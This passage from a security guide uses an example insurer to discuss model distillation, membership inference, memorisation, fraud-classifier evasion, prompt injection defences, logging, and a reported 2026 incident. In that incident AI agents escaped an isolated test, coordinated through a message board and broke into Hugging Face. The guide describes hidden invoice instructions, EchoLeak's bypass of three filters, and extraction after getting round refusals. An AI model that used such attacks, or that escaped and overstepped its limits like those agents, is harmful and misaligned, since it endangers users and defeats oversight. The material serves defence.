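Anthropic cites IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations by other companies as evidence for the February campaigns. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and timing, and Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many of the accounts came through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

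Shared prompts and payment methods are good evidence that accounts belong together, but linking them to a particular company depends on metadata that Anthropic holds and outsiders can't check. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. The query volumes don't show how much the student models improved. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company couldn't quantify them precisely.

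Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers instructed Google's Gemini model to keep its reasoning in the user's language, apparently to copy that reasoning in languages other than English. The group says Google's systems detected the attack in real time, and attributes extraction attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world.

The US government joined the accusations in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six firms and said they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025.

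#### Replies, and the dispute over theft

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it reported the February claims. Moonshot declined to comment on the government's advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The company had earlier told a Chinese newspaper that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to the architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence in the Kimi K3 case.

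China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington defends American companies' training on the world's writing as fair use but calls training on those companies' outputs an attack.

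A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents supports part of the American account. It found that Chinese companies and universities were widely using answers from American models as training data, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The article also notes that this practice, called distillation, is not illegal and is common elsewhere. The documents do not show that the accused companies opened thousands of false accounts.

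The charge of a double standard is fair when it concerns distillation itself. It doesn't excuse lying about one's identity to get a service and then breaking its terms, which is what Anthropic alleges happened. The insurer can therefore forbid customers to train models on its assistant's answers without deciding whether distillation is theft. If it uses another company's model to write artificial claims, it must also follow that company's terms.

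Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. If the insurer's translation supplier did this, foreign repair invoices would reach a company that has no contract with the insurer. The supplier's contract should therefore name every company that may process the invoices.

### Learning about the training data

#### Membership inference

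An attacker who used membership inference to show that someone's record was in the insurer's training data would learn that the person had made a claim. Attackers usually rely on the model assigning slightly higher probability to texts it was trained on. They compare a text's probability with that of similar texts and set a threshold for deciding whether it was in the training data.

Researchers often report the result as an AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random outside record. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. In 2024, Duan and colleagues tested several attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most barely beat guessing. Some earlier attacks had succeeded on test sets in which the outside texts were newer than the training texts, so they were detecting differences in date.

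In 2025, Hayes and colleagues tested a stronger attack on models of up to 1 billion parameters. They trained many comparison models, some with a given record and some without it. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

These results offer the insurer limited reassurance because fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset several times, whereas a large model sees most texts only once or a few times among trillions of tokens during its main training. In 2024, Fu and colleagues reported an AUC of about 0.9 against fine-tuned language models.

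#### Model inversion

In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues demonstrated model inversion on a face recognition model. They started with a person's name and access to the model's confidence scores, then adjusted an image until the model gave it a high confidence score for that person. This produced a recognisable face.

The method worked because each category in the model represented one person. The insurer's fraud classifier has only two categories, so inverting it would more likely produce a typical suspicious claim than anyone's actual claim, though that could still help a fraudster. Language models don't have a category for each person either, and the strongest evidence of leaks from them involves text they have memorised.

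#### Memorised text

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues measured how much open-weight models had memorised of various books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time, but very little of most other books.

Commercial models with safeguards can also repeat long passages of their training data. In January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues reported extracting about 96% of a book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting round its refusals. They extracted only about 4% from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue.

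Famous books are an extreme case because copies and quotations of them appear all over the web, while a claimant's letter appears once in the insurer's data. But an attacker would need only one sentence with a name and a diagnosis, not 96% of the letter. The insurer therefore can't use the book experiments to determine how much its assistant has memorised, and has to run its own tests.

### What the defences cost honest users

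| Defence | What it hinders | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Distillation and repeated probing | Heavy users have to wait |
| Identity checks | Networks of false accounts | Delay, and more personal data for the provider to protect |
| Withholding scores | Exact extraction and many membership attacks | Developers lose a way to control or check outputs |
| Query-pattern detection | Large coordinated campaigns | Some wrongly blocked accounts; the provider compares everyone's questions |
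| Watermarks | Nothing directly, but they can help prove distillation later | Slightly restricted wording |
| Removing duplicates | Memorised text | Almost none |
| Removing personal data | Exposure of individuals | Lost detail that may matter for some answers |
| Differential privacy | Membership inference and memorised text | Less accurate answers for everyone |

#### Limits, checks and altered answers

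The reported campaigns show how much a rate limit depends on identity checks. At the claimed peak of the Alibaba campaign, 3,500 accounts would have averaged about 860 exchanges each per day, so a daily limit of 100 exchanges per account would have forced the operators to find many more accounts. The same limit might never have affected the February campaigns, which averaged about 670 exchanges per account over their whole length. Anthropic responded by tightening its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups.

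Neither measure stops someone from buying records of other people's conversations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought records of conversations from legitimate accounts.

Withholding scores has little effect on users who only read text, but it affects developers more, because some use logit bias to keep outputs in a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with an option to block chosen tokens, which would preserve part of this use. A provider could also forbid logit bias and log probabilities in the same query, because the combination makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Adding noise to the scores would also hinder the attack, but could make the model less useful.

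Detection systems look for many accounts asking repetitive questions about one narrow skill. An attacker can vary the wording to avoid detection. To catch questions spread over many accounts, a provider has to pool its customers' queries, which creates a privacy risk. False alarms also take up staff time.

The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the student model learns less. This may suit a company that sells a general chatbot, but an insurer shouldn't do it, because a claimant wrongly flagged as a distiller could receive incorrect information about their cover and act on it.

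A watermark makes a model choose certain tokens more often, in a secret pattern. Another model trained on many of the watermarked answers can pick up traces of that pattern, but paraphrasing the answers before training weakens the traces. The insurer would also need access to the rival's model to look for these traces.

Some evidence suggests that safeguards slow distillation. The Business Times cites an anonymous source who said that Z.AI's next flagship model was late partly because of such safeguards. New restrictions on computing power threatened to delay the model further. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic measure that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract Claude's reasoning. The measure also prevents developers from editing histories for legitimate reasons.

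#### Cleaning the data

Removing duplicates from training data reduces memorisation with little downside. In 2022, Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated text repeated memorised passages about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same quality.

Personal data are harder to remove completely. If each of the insurer's 40,000 claims contains five personal details and a tool catches 99% of them, 2,000 details remain. The insurer should still run the tool, because its assistant can learn how to explain a settlement without claimants' personal details.

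#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much the results can differ with and without the record. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for that guarantee to fail, and developers keep it far below one divided by the number of records. If both are 0, the trained model gives no information about whether the record was there. At an ε of 0.1, any result can be at most about 11% more likely with the record than without it. At 2, it can be about 7.4 times as likely, and at 10 about 22,000 times, which is a very weak guarantee.

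Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain claim was in the training data. Ignoring δ, an epsilon of 2 means that studying the model can raise that estimate to at most 88%. With an epsilon of 0.1, the maximum is about 52%.

Software usually achieves this during training by capping how far each example can change the weights and then adding random noise. The noise also hides useful patterns. VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google released in September 2025, was trained entirely this way, with an epsilon of at most 2. It scored about 26% on ARC-Challenge, a set of mostly four-option science questions, while Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored about 38%. Guessing would score about 25%, so VaultGemma barely did better than chance on this test. The gap between the two models was smaller on some other tests, and Google compared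 VaultGemma's overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a person who appears in many sequences has less protection. If the insurer protected each claim with an epsilon of 2, the epsilon for a customer with five claims would be 10.

### The insurer's choices

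The insurer decides not to use differential privacy for now. Applying it only to fine-tuning would reduce accuracy less than training a whole model with it, but a 400-person company would struggle to tune it well. The insurer chooses three cheaper measures and will reconsider if its tests show that the assistant repeats training data.

The assistant returns text without token probabilities, and claimants and garages never see the classifier's fraud score. Hiding the score is especially important if the classifier is simple. A linear model with 30 inputs has 30 weights and one constant, so someone who could submit 31 suitable claims and see their exact scores could solve for all 31 numbers. They could then design false claims that pass. Payment decisions still reveal something about the score, but much less per claim.

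**Limits for each user.** Each policyholder can ask the assistant 30 questions a day, after which a member of staff takes over. A rival who wanted 100,000 answers would need:

100,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 3,333 account-days

That is more than two months with 50 accounts. The insurer gives accounts only to policyholders, so it needs no new identity check, and the rival would have to buy 50 policies. Few honest claimants will reach the limit.

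After cleaning the fine-tuning data, engineers add 300 marker strings. These are invented sentences, each with a made-up name and a random four-digit code, such as "Tavin Orrelsk's locker code is 4829". Each sentence appears once, like a real claim. After training, the engineers give the assistant the start of each sentence and check whether it supplies the right code. Lucky guesses are unlikely, because 300 random guesses among 10,000 possible codes would produce an average of only 0.03 correct codes.

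A model can memorise a code without producing it in this test. The engineers have the weights, so they can also rank all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gives them. Carlini and colleagues introduced a measure for this in 2019, called exposure:

exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank of the true code)

A code that the model hasn't memorised will typically rank near the middle, at about 5,000, which gives an exposure of 1, while the top rank gives 13.3. The engineers run the same calculation on 300 similar sentences that they never planted. If the planted codes rank clearly higher than the unplanted ones, the model has memorised some of its training data, even if no claimant has seen any of it yet.

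Testing more markers gives the insurer a tighter upper limit on how much the assistant would repeat. If the assistant repeats none of 20 markers, the insurer can be 95% confident only that it would repeat fewer than about 14% of such sentences. For 40,000 claims, that could mean up to about 5,600. If it repeats none of 300 markers, the limit falls to about 1%, or 400 claims. These are rough estimates, because real claims may be easier or harder to memorise than invented sentences.

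If the test fails, the team can train for fewer passes, remove more detail, or keep the sensitive facts out of the weights and in the retrieval store, where the permission check applies. The test takes about 20 hours a year, which costs €1,600 at €80 an hour. A leak could cost €2,000,000, so the test pays for itself if it reduces the annual probability of a leak by 0.08 percentage points. The team keeps the register's current figure of 1.5% until it has the first results.

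## Hostile inputs: evasion, prompt injection and the permissions of agents

An attacker can get a false claim paid without stealing or poisoning a model. The insurer has to accept claim forms and documents from every customer, and a carefully prepared form or document can change what the fraud classifier or the claims assistant does.

### Evasion

In evasion, a fraudster changes details of a claim to lower the classifier's score while leaving the fraud intact. Suppose a classifier adds up points and flags any claim that scores 50 or more. A fraudster who invents a car repair can avoid the flag by changing a few details to bring the score below 50.

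| Detail of the false claim | Points | Change | Points afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed 9 days after the policy began | 25 | Wait until day 31 | 0 |
| Garage unknown to the insurer | 15 | None | 15 |
| Round amount of €2,000 | 10 | Claim €1,987 | 0 |
| No photo of the damage | 8 | Send a photo of another car | 0 |
| Total | 58 | | 15 |

The repair is still fictitious, and disguising it cost the fraudster €13 and took three weeks. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) reports attacks that succeeded against fraud detection models by changing only a few values, and includes an experiment on a system in commercial use.

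#### Training on disguised frauds

Adversarial training adds disguised frauds, labelled as fraud, to the training data. Melo, Bravo and colleagues tried this on a model that detects card fraud in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023). Their software altered a payment's amount, time, location or card, then updated the figures that depended on those details, such as the number of payments in the past 24 hours. It searched for the changes that lowered the fraud score most and trained the model on the altered payments. It then searched again, because a retrained model has new weaknesses.

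The researchers measured how much fraud the model caught while wrongly flagging at most 1% of honest payments. Under moderate attacks, adversarial training prevented a drop of about 30% in this measure. Under the most aggressive attacks, the model trained without it did no better than guessing. When nobody was attacking, adversarial training reduced performance by 4% to 7%.

The insurer's classifier normally catches 180 of the 200 frauds in its test set and needs 170 to pass. If the loss carried over directly, the classifier would catch about 173 with a 4% loss and 167 with a 7% loss, which would fail the test. The insurer would then have to decide whether better resistance to disguised fraud is worth missing more ordinary fraud. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the research, found that adversarial training was the most common defence, used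 in 18 studies, but that balancing robustness with ordinary accuracy was still difficult. It also notes that researchers have done little to test attacks against defended models.

#### Checking the inputs

Input checks compare a claim with records that the fraudster can't alter. The insurer can take the policy's start date from its own database, look up the garage in the business register and search for the same photo in earlier claims. These checks leave the model unchanged, so they don't reduce its accuracy on claims that pass. But they can stop claims from honest customers who mistype a date or use a garage that has just moved. If this happens to 1% of the roughly 4,900 honest claims a month, staff have to clear 49 claims, which takes about eight hours at ten minutes each.

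The insurer should also prefer details that are hard to fake. Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud experts and scored the difficulty of each change on a scale of 100. Faking a location scored 4, and switching to a completely different card scored 49. A garage's five-year record of undisputed repairs is therefore much better evidence than the location of a claimant's phone.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

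The claims assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection because a language model can follow instructions in the text it processes. In direct prompt injection, the person using the assistant supplies the instruction. For example, a claimant might write that the head of claims has already approved the payment and that the assistant should release it.

In indirect prompt injection, the instruction is in material that the assistant reads while doing its work. Suppose an honest claimant uploads a garage's invoice for €50. White text on the invoice's white background instructs any AI system processing it to approve €500 and leave this out of its summary. The claimant sees a normal invoice, but the assistant receives all the text. An invoice that merely states a false price is ordinary fraud, which staff can look for in the usual ways.

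#### Why the SQL remedy doesn't work

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for something else, such as a surname. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which has a placeholder for the surname and never treats the text entered there as a command.

A language model reads instructions and documents as one run of text, with no enforced separation between them. The insurer can label the invoice as data, but the label is also text, and the model may ignore it. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that training models to prioritise instructions has the same weakness, because it adds a distinction that the technology doesn't enforce.

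David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The insurer's search program risked showing one claimant another's file, but engineers could remove that confusion by checking who was asking. They can't remove it inside a language model, so they have to limit what a confused model can do. If the remaining risk is too high, he suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

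#### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions worded as an ordinary business request. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material and, following its instructions, put that material into the web address of an image. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the material to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

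Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, another for outside links and a list of approved addresses. The researchers got past all three, using an approved Microsoft service to relay the request. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by May 2025, before it was publicly disclosed in June, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. EchoLeak shows that such a theft was possible in a widely used product, but not how often attackers succeed.

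Prompt injection attempts occur outside the laboratory. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, cite research that documented injected instructions on public web pages and in other online sources.

### Filters and trained resistance

Developers can make injection harder by training a model to ignore instructions in documents, marking outside text as untrusted or filtering it first. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Adaptive attacks, which testers adjust to the defence they face, have easily bypassed defences that had reported a success rate of 0%, according to Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

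The same researchers ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to trigger, so an attacker without that information who sent a single message would probably succeed less often.

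In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if it also left no trace in the agent's final reply. In one, an email assistant marked a message about a contract deadline as read and then gave the user a normal summary of the inbox. The insurer's staff therefore shouldn't rely on the assistant's summary to discover an attack, and need the payment log and the original document.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the competition has continued, with rounds up to August 2026 and scenarios that include unintended payments. Three other sources give newer figures. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives Anthropic's results on a test by Gray Swan, the company that runs the competition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's results on its own tests. *When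 the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested instructions placed in documents.

| Source | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Schneier on Security | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% on one attempt, 20.0% within 15 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% within 15 attempts |
| TechRepublic | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% direct, 3.77% indirect |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% indirect |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% |
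| | GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.5% |

These rates depend heavily on the test. Luna was the least resistant of the three GPT-5.6 models in Anthropic's results and the most resistant to indirect attacks in OpenAI's, so a buyer can't reliably compare two suppliers using the figures each publishes for its own models. Some suppliers don't publish figures, and VentureBeat found no published injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models.

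Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, operated a graphical interface, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is progress, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Attackers also choose their methods after seeing what fails.

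The insurer can't assume that its assistant is as resistant as a leading commercial model. The assistant has 8 billion parameters, as does the Llama model that failed in 85.5% of tests. If an attacker submitted 60 invoices, that failure rate would result in about 51 false payments, worth €25,500 at €500 each. A rate of 2% would result in one or two. A more resistant model is therefore worth considering, although using a hosted one would mean sending claimants' documents to another company. But a low average failure rate doesn't limit the insurer's total losses, and the insurer needs a limit because its assistant pays out money.

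### Designs that limit the damage

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose a strict rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow the rule to different degrees by giving up some of the agent's flexibility. The insurance examples are invented.

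| Design | How it works | Possible use | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Send the right claim form | Trigger the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its steps before it reads outside material | Read an invoice, then draft a letter | Change the letter's contents |
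| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns only a simple value | Extract the total from each invoice | Falsify the value for that document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads untrusted text | Summarise medical reports | Make the summary wrong |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program before outside material arrives | Handle a claim with several steps | Supply false values to the program |
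| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Answer from the policy terms alone | Influence which terms the system looks up |

#### CaMeL and its price

CaMeL, published in 2025, combines the dual LLM and code designs. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and can block a step, for example if it would send private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

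Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models, in systems where one agent assigns tasks to others. Prompt injection succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. Almost all the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might.

The protection made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the agents' completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write a program for data it hasn't seen.

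The few attacks that still succeeded exploited the handover between agents. One agent read a web page containing an instruction and included the text in its request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as trustworthy. The researchers prevented this by making agents pass outside text separately from instructions. No attacks succeeded after that change, but the average completion rate fell by another 3.2 points. If the insurer adds a second agent, it can't assume that protecting each agent will protect the whole system.

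Separating instructions from data also leaves the data open to manipulation. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that an injection can't add an action to a fixed plan but can make an answer wrong. In one of its examples, the model that reads private notes copies them into a reply, which the plan then sends. Labels that track private data can prevent this, but if the plan's next step depends on a private fact, an outsider who sees which step it took can still learn the fact.

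#### Keeping three abilities apart

An agent is especially dangerous if it can read text from outsiders, see private data and send data out. The EchoLeak attack needed all three: an outsider's email, the company's files and an image that loaded from the internet. Removing any one of them would have stopped the attack.

The insurer's assistant currently has all three abilities. CaMeL alone wouldn't solve this, because it treats the user's request as trusted and some of the insurer's users are fraudsters. The insurer's engineers therefore write the payment procedure themselves and divide the work.

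| Part | Outsiders' text | Private data | Outward action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader, a language model | One uploaded document at a time | Only what that document contains | None; returns an amount, a date and a garage number |
| Conversation model, a language model | The claimant's messages | The claimant's own file | Replies to that claimant |
| Payment software, no language model | Only the three values from the reader | Claims and bank details | Payments within fixed limits |

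The conversation model still has all three abilities, but only within one claimant's affairs. This follows a rule David C quotes from a public discussion: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A claimant who tricks the conversation model gets access only to a file they already have permission to read.

Hidden text in an invoice can now do little except change the three values. The reader might still return €500 for a €50 repair, so the payment software compares the amount with the garage's estimate. The division also makes the assistant less helpful, because it can't split a payment between two garages when a claimant asks. A member of staff has to handle such requests.

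### Payment rules outside the model

The payment software accepts only a claim number and an amount. It takes the bank account from the claims database, so an injected instruction to pay someone else has no effect. To change an account, a claimant must log in with a second factor and wait seven days. A dishonest policyholder can still try to get money paid to their own account, but the insurer knows whose account it is.

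The existing €500 limit applies to a single payment and sets no maximum for the day. The assistant holds 2,000 conversations a day, so if an attacker could trigger one payment in each, the insurer could lose:

2,000 × €500 = €1,000,000

With a cap of 20 automatic payments a day, the maximum is:

20 × €500 = €10,000

The insurer already holds any payment that would take one bank account above €2,000 in a day. Without the cap, an attacker would need 500 accounts to take the full €1 million. That is a serious obstacle, but the hold alone doesn't guarantee a limit on the total loss.

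The cap keeps the loss from a single attack to the insurer's limit of €10,000 only if someone notices the attack within a day. Over an unattended weekend, an attacker could trigger 20 payments on each day and take €20,000. The counter should therefore return to zero only after a member of staff has reviewed the previous payments. It must also be in the payment software and cover every copy of the assistant, since two copies with separate counters could make 40 payments. Engineers can test it by submitting 21 valid test claims and checking that the software holds the last one.

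A person has to approve every payment above €500 and every payment after the first 20 each day. On an ordinary day, about 15 claims qualify for automatic payment, so few honest customers have to wait. After a storm, 60 might qualify. At five minutes each, the extra 40 would take more than three hours to approve. An attacker could also use up the 20 automatic payments to delay other people's claims.

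Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. The approval screen should show the original document, with any hidden text made visible, next to the amount and the account holder's name. It should leave out the assistant's recommendation, because the attacker may have written it. Staff should also know that they are allowed to leave payments until the next day, so that they don't approve the last ones without reading them.

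Finally, the insurer blocks internet access for both language models, leaving them only the internal services they need. The claimants' website doesn't load outside images in replies. Engineers have to check whether any approved service can fetch other addresses, as the one in EchoLeak could. The block also limits the damage if an agent exceeds its task without an attacker's help, as some AI laboratories' agents did in 2026.

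The team estimates that these measures would cut the annual probability of payment fraud by prompt injection from 50% to 15%, mainly because an outsider can no longer choose the account. They would also reduce the stolen money from €30,000 to at most €10,000, but the €50,000 for investigating and for settling claims by hand would remain. The expected annual loss would be:

15% × (€10,000 + €50,000) = €9,000

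That is €31,000 less than before, for measures that cost about €15,000 a year in development and staff time. The total loss from one attack would still exceed the insurer's limit, so a manager has to sign an exception or find a cheaper way to keep settling claims during an investigation.

### An identity for each agent

Like the insurer's other programs, the document reader and the conversation model each need their own identity. An agent also needs to prove whom it is acting for. When a claimant opens a conversation about a claim, the login system can issue a token, a short-lived digital pass that names the agent, the claimant and the claim. The conversation model presents this token whenever it requests a file. If an injected instruction makes it request another customer's claim, the claims system refuses because the token doesn't cover that file.

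A valid identity limits what an agent can reach and gives investigators a record of who was using it. It doesn't prevent prompt injection, because an agent following injected instructions still presents a genuine token.

Standards for agent identity and authorization are still developing. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible NIST project on applying existing identity standards to agents. One of these standards is OAuth, which is widely used to issue tokens. The draft covers how to identify agents, grant them rights, link them to the people they act for, log their actions and track the data that influenced them.

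The draft also raises questions that NIST hasn't settled. One is how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. The insurer largely avoids this problem for payments because its engineers have fixed the steps in advance. Another is whether someone who is allowed to read several documents separately should also be allowed to read an agent's combined answer. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference session on NIST's next steps, reports that the draft received more than 600 formal responses.

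The proposed project focuses on agents inside organisations and initially leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. The insurer will need its own rule for these, because claimants may start using AI agents to file claims. For now, the insurer can give such an agent the same rights and limits as the claimant whose login it uses, and treat everything the agent sends as untrusted text.

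## Monitoring, incident response and recovery

The insurer's payment cap limits the loss from an attack, but somebody still has to notice the attack, stop it and repair whatever it changed. All three tasks depend on records that the insurer starts keeping before anything goes wrong.

### What to log, and for how long

ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on event logs, A.6.2.8, but the insurer has to choose most of the contents and the storage periods itself.

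| Stage | What to log | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Data changes | Who added, deleted or relabelled each record, with the old value | As long as a model trained on the data is in use |
| Training runs | Hashes of the data, code and resulting weights; settings; who started the run | As long as the model, or a later one built on it, is in use |
| Weight access | Every read, copy and export, with the account and number of bytes | Two years |
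| Prompts | Claimants' messages and documents; version of the system prompt | Text for six months; time, account and claim number for two years |
| Retrieved documents | Identifier and version of each passage, without its text | Two years |
| Tool calls | The action, its values, the result and whose token the agent used | Two years |
| Outputs | Answers and fraud scores, with the model version | Text for six months; scores for two years |

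If each of the assistant's 2,000 daily conversations adds 100 kilobytes, a full year's log takes up 73 gigabytes and costs only about €1.50 a month to store. Privacy is the main reason to limit how long the text is kept. Six months of text covers about 360,000 conversations, nine times the number of claims in the archive, and a thief who got the log could read those conversations without having to extract anything from the model.

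The log therefore needs its own line in the risk register. The insurer's software should remove passwords and bank details before writing an entry, and record everyone who reads an entry. Programs that write to the log can't change or delete existing entries, so a separate job deletes old text and handles claimants' deletion requests. Two people must approve that job.

Keeping logs for six months is a compromise, since a shorter period would expose less data but some intrusions are discovered only after months. The EU AI Act also sets six months as the minimum for keeping the automatic logs of high-risk systems.

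### Why most alerts are false

Each conversation sets off about 100 requests between the insurer's programs, such as searches, permission checks and file lookups, which makes 200,000 a day. Suppose 20 of them are hostile, and a detector catches 95% of hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

95% × 20 = 19 true alerts

1% × 199,980 ≈ 2,000 false alerts

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. Checking them all at five minutes each takes 168 hours a day, a full day's work for 21 people.

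A detector that caught all 20 attacks would still raise 2,000 false alerts, so a higher catch rate doesn't help. The insurer has to reduce the false alerts, and each way of doing so misses some attacks. The rates below are invented.

| Arrangement | True alerts | False alerts | Hours of checking a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 19 | 2,000 | 168 |
| Stricter threshold: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 14 | 200 | 18 |
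| Second check on flagged requests: keeps 90% of true alerts and 2% of false ones | 17 | 40 | 5 |
| First detector, applied only to 2,000 requests that involve payments, bank details or claim files, 12 of them hostile | 11 | 20 | 3 |

The second check works this well only if it uses different evidence from the first. For example, the first check could analyze the wording of a request and the second could compare the amount with the garage's estimate. Two language models reading the same text would make many of the same mistakes.

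The narrower rule misses eight hostile requests. The insurer can accept this if those requests can't move money or open a file, but it must then check query volumes weekly to spot a rival collecting answers.

Some rules don't need a detector. For example, the conversation model should never request a file that its token doesn't cover, so every refusal by the claims system should trigger an alert. Staff can also group alerts by account, so that 19 alerts about one claimant are handled as a single case. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company discovered its July break-in by combining signals in this way, after a language model had separated likely threats from the daily noise.

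### Two incidents that tested planning

#### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and 700 that joined the attack. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

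| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator-level control of a shared service; they take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
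| 7 July | Tests of hacking ability resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its agents' role; it stops the tests and informs Hugging Face |

OpenAI had at least three chances to contain the agents before the break-in. On 5 July, its responders repaired the service but did not address why the agents had attacked it. The agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response did not know about the agents' message board or why it mattered, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. The insurer should therefore keep one incident list for both security faults and odd model behaviour, and require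 a written explanation of the cause before any restart.

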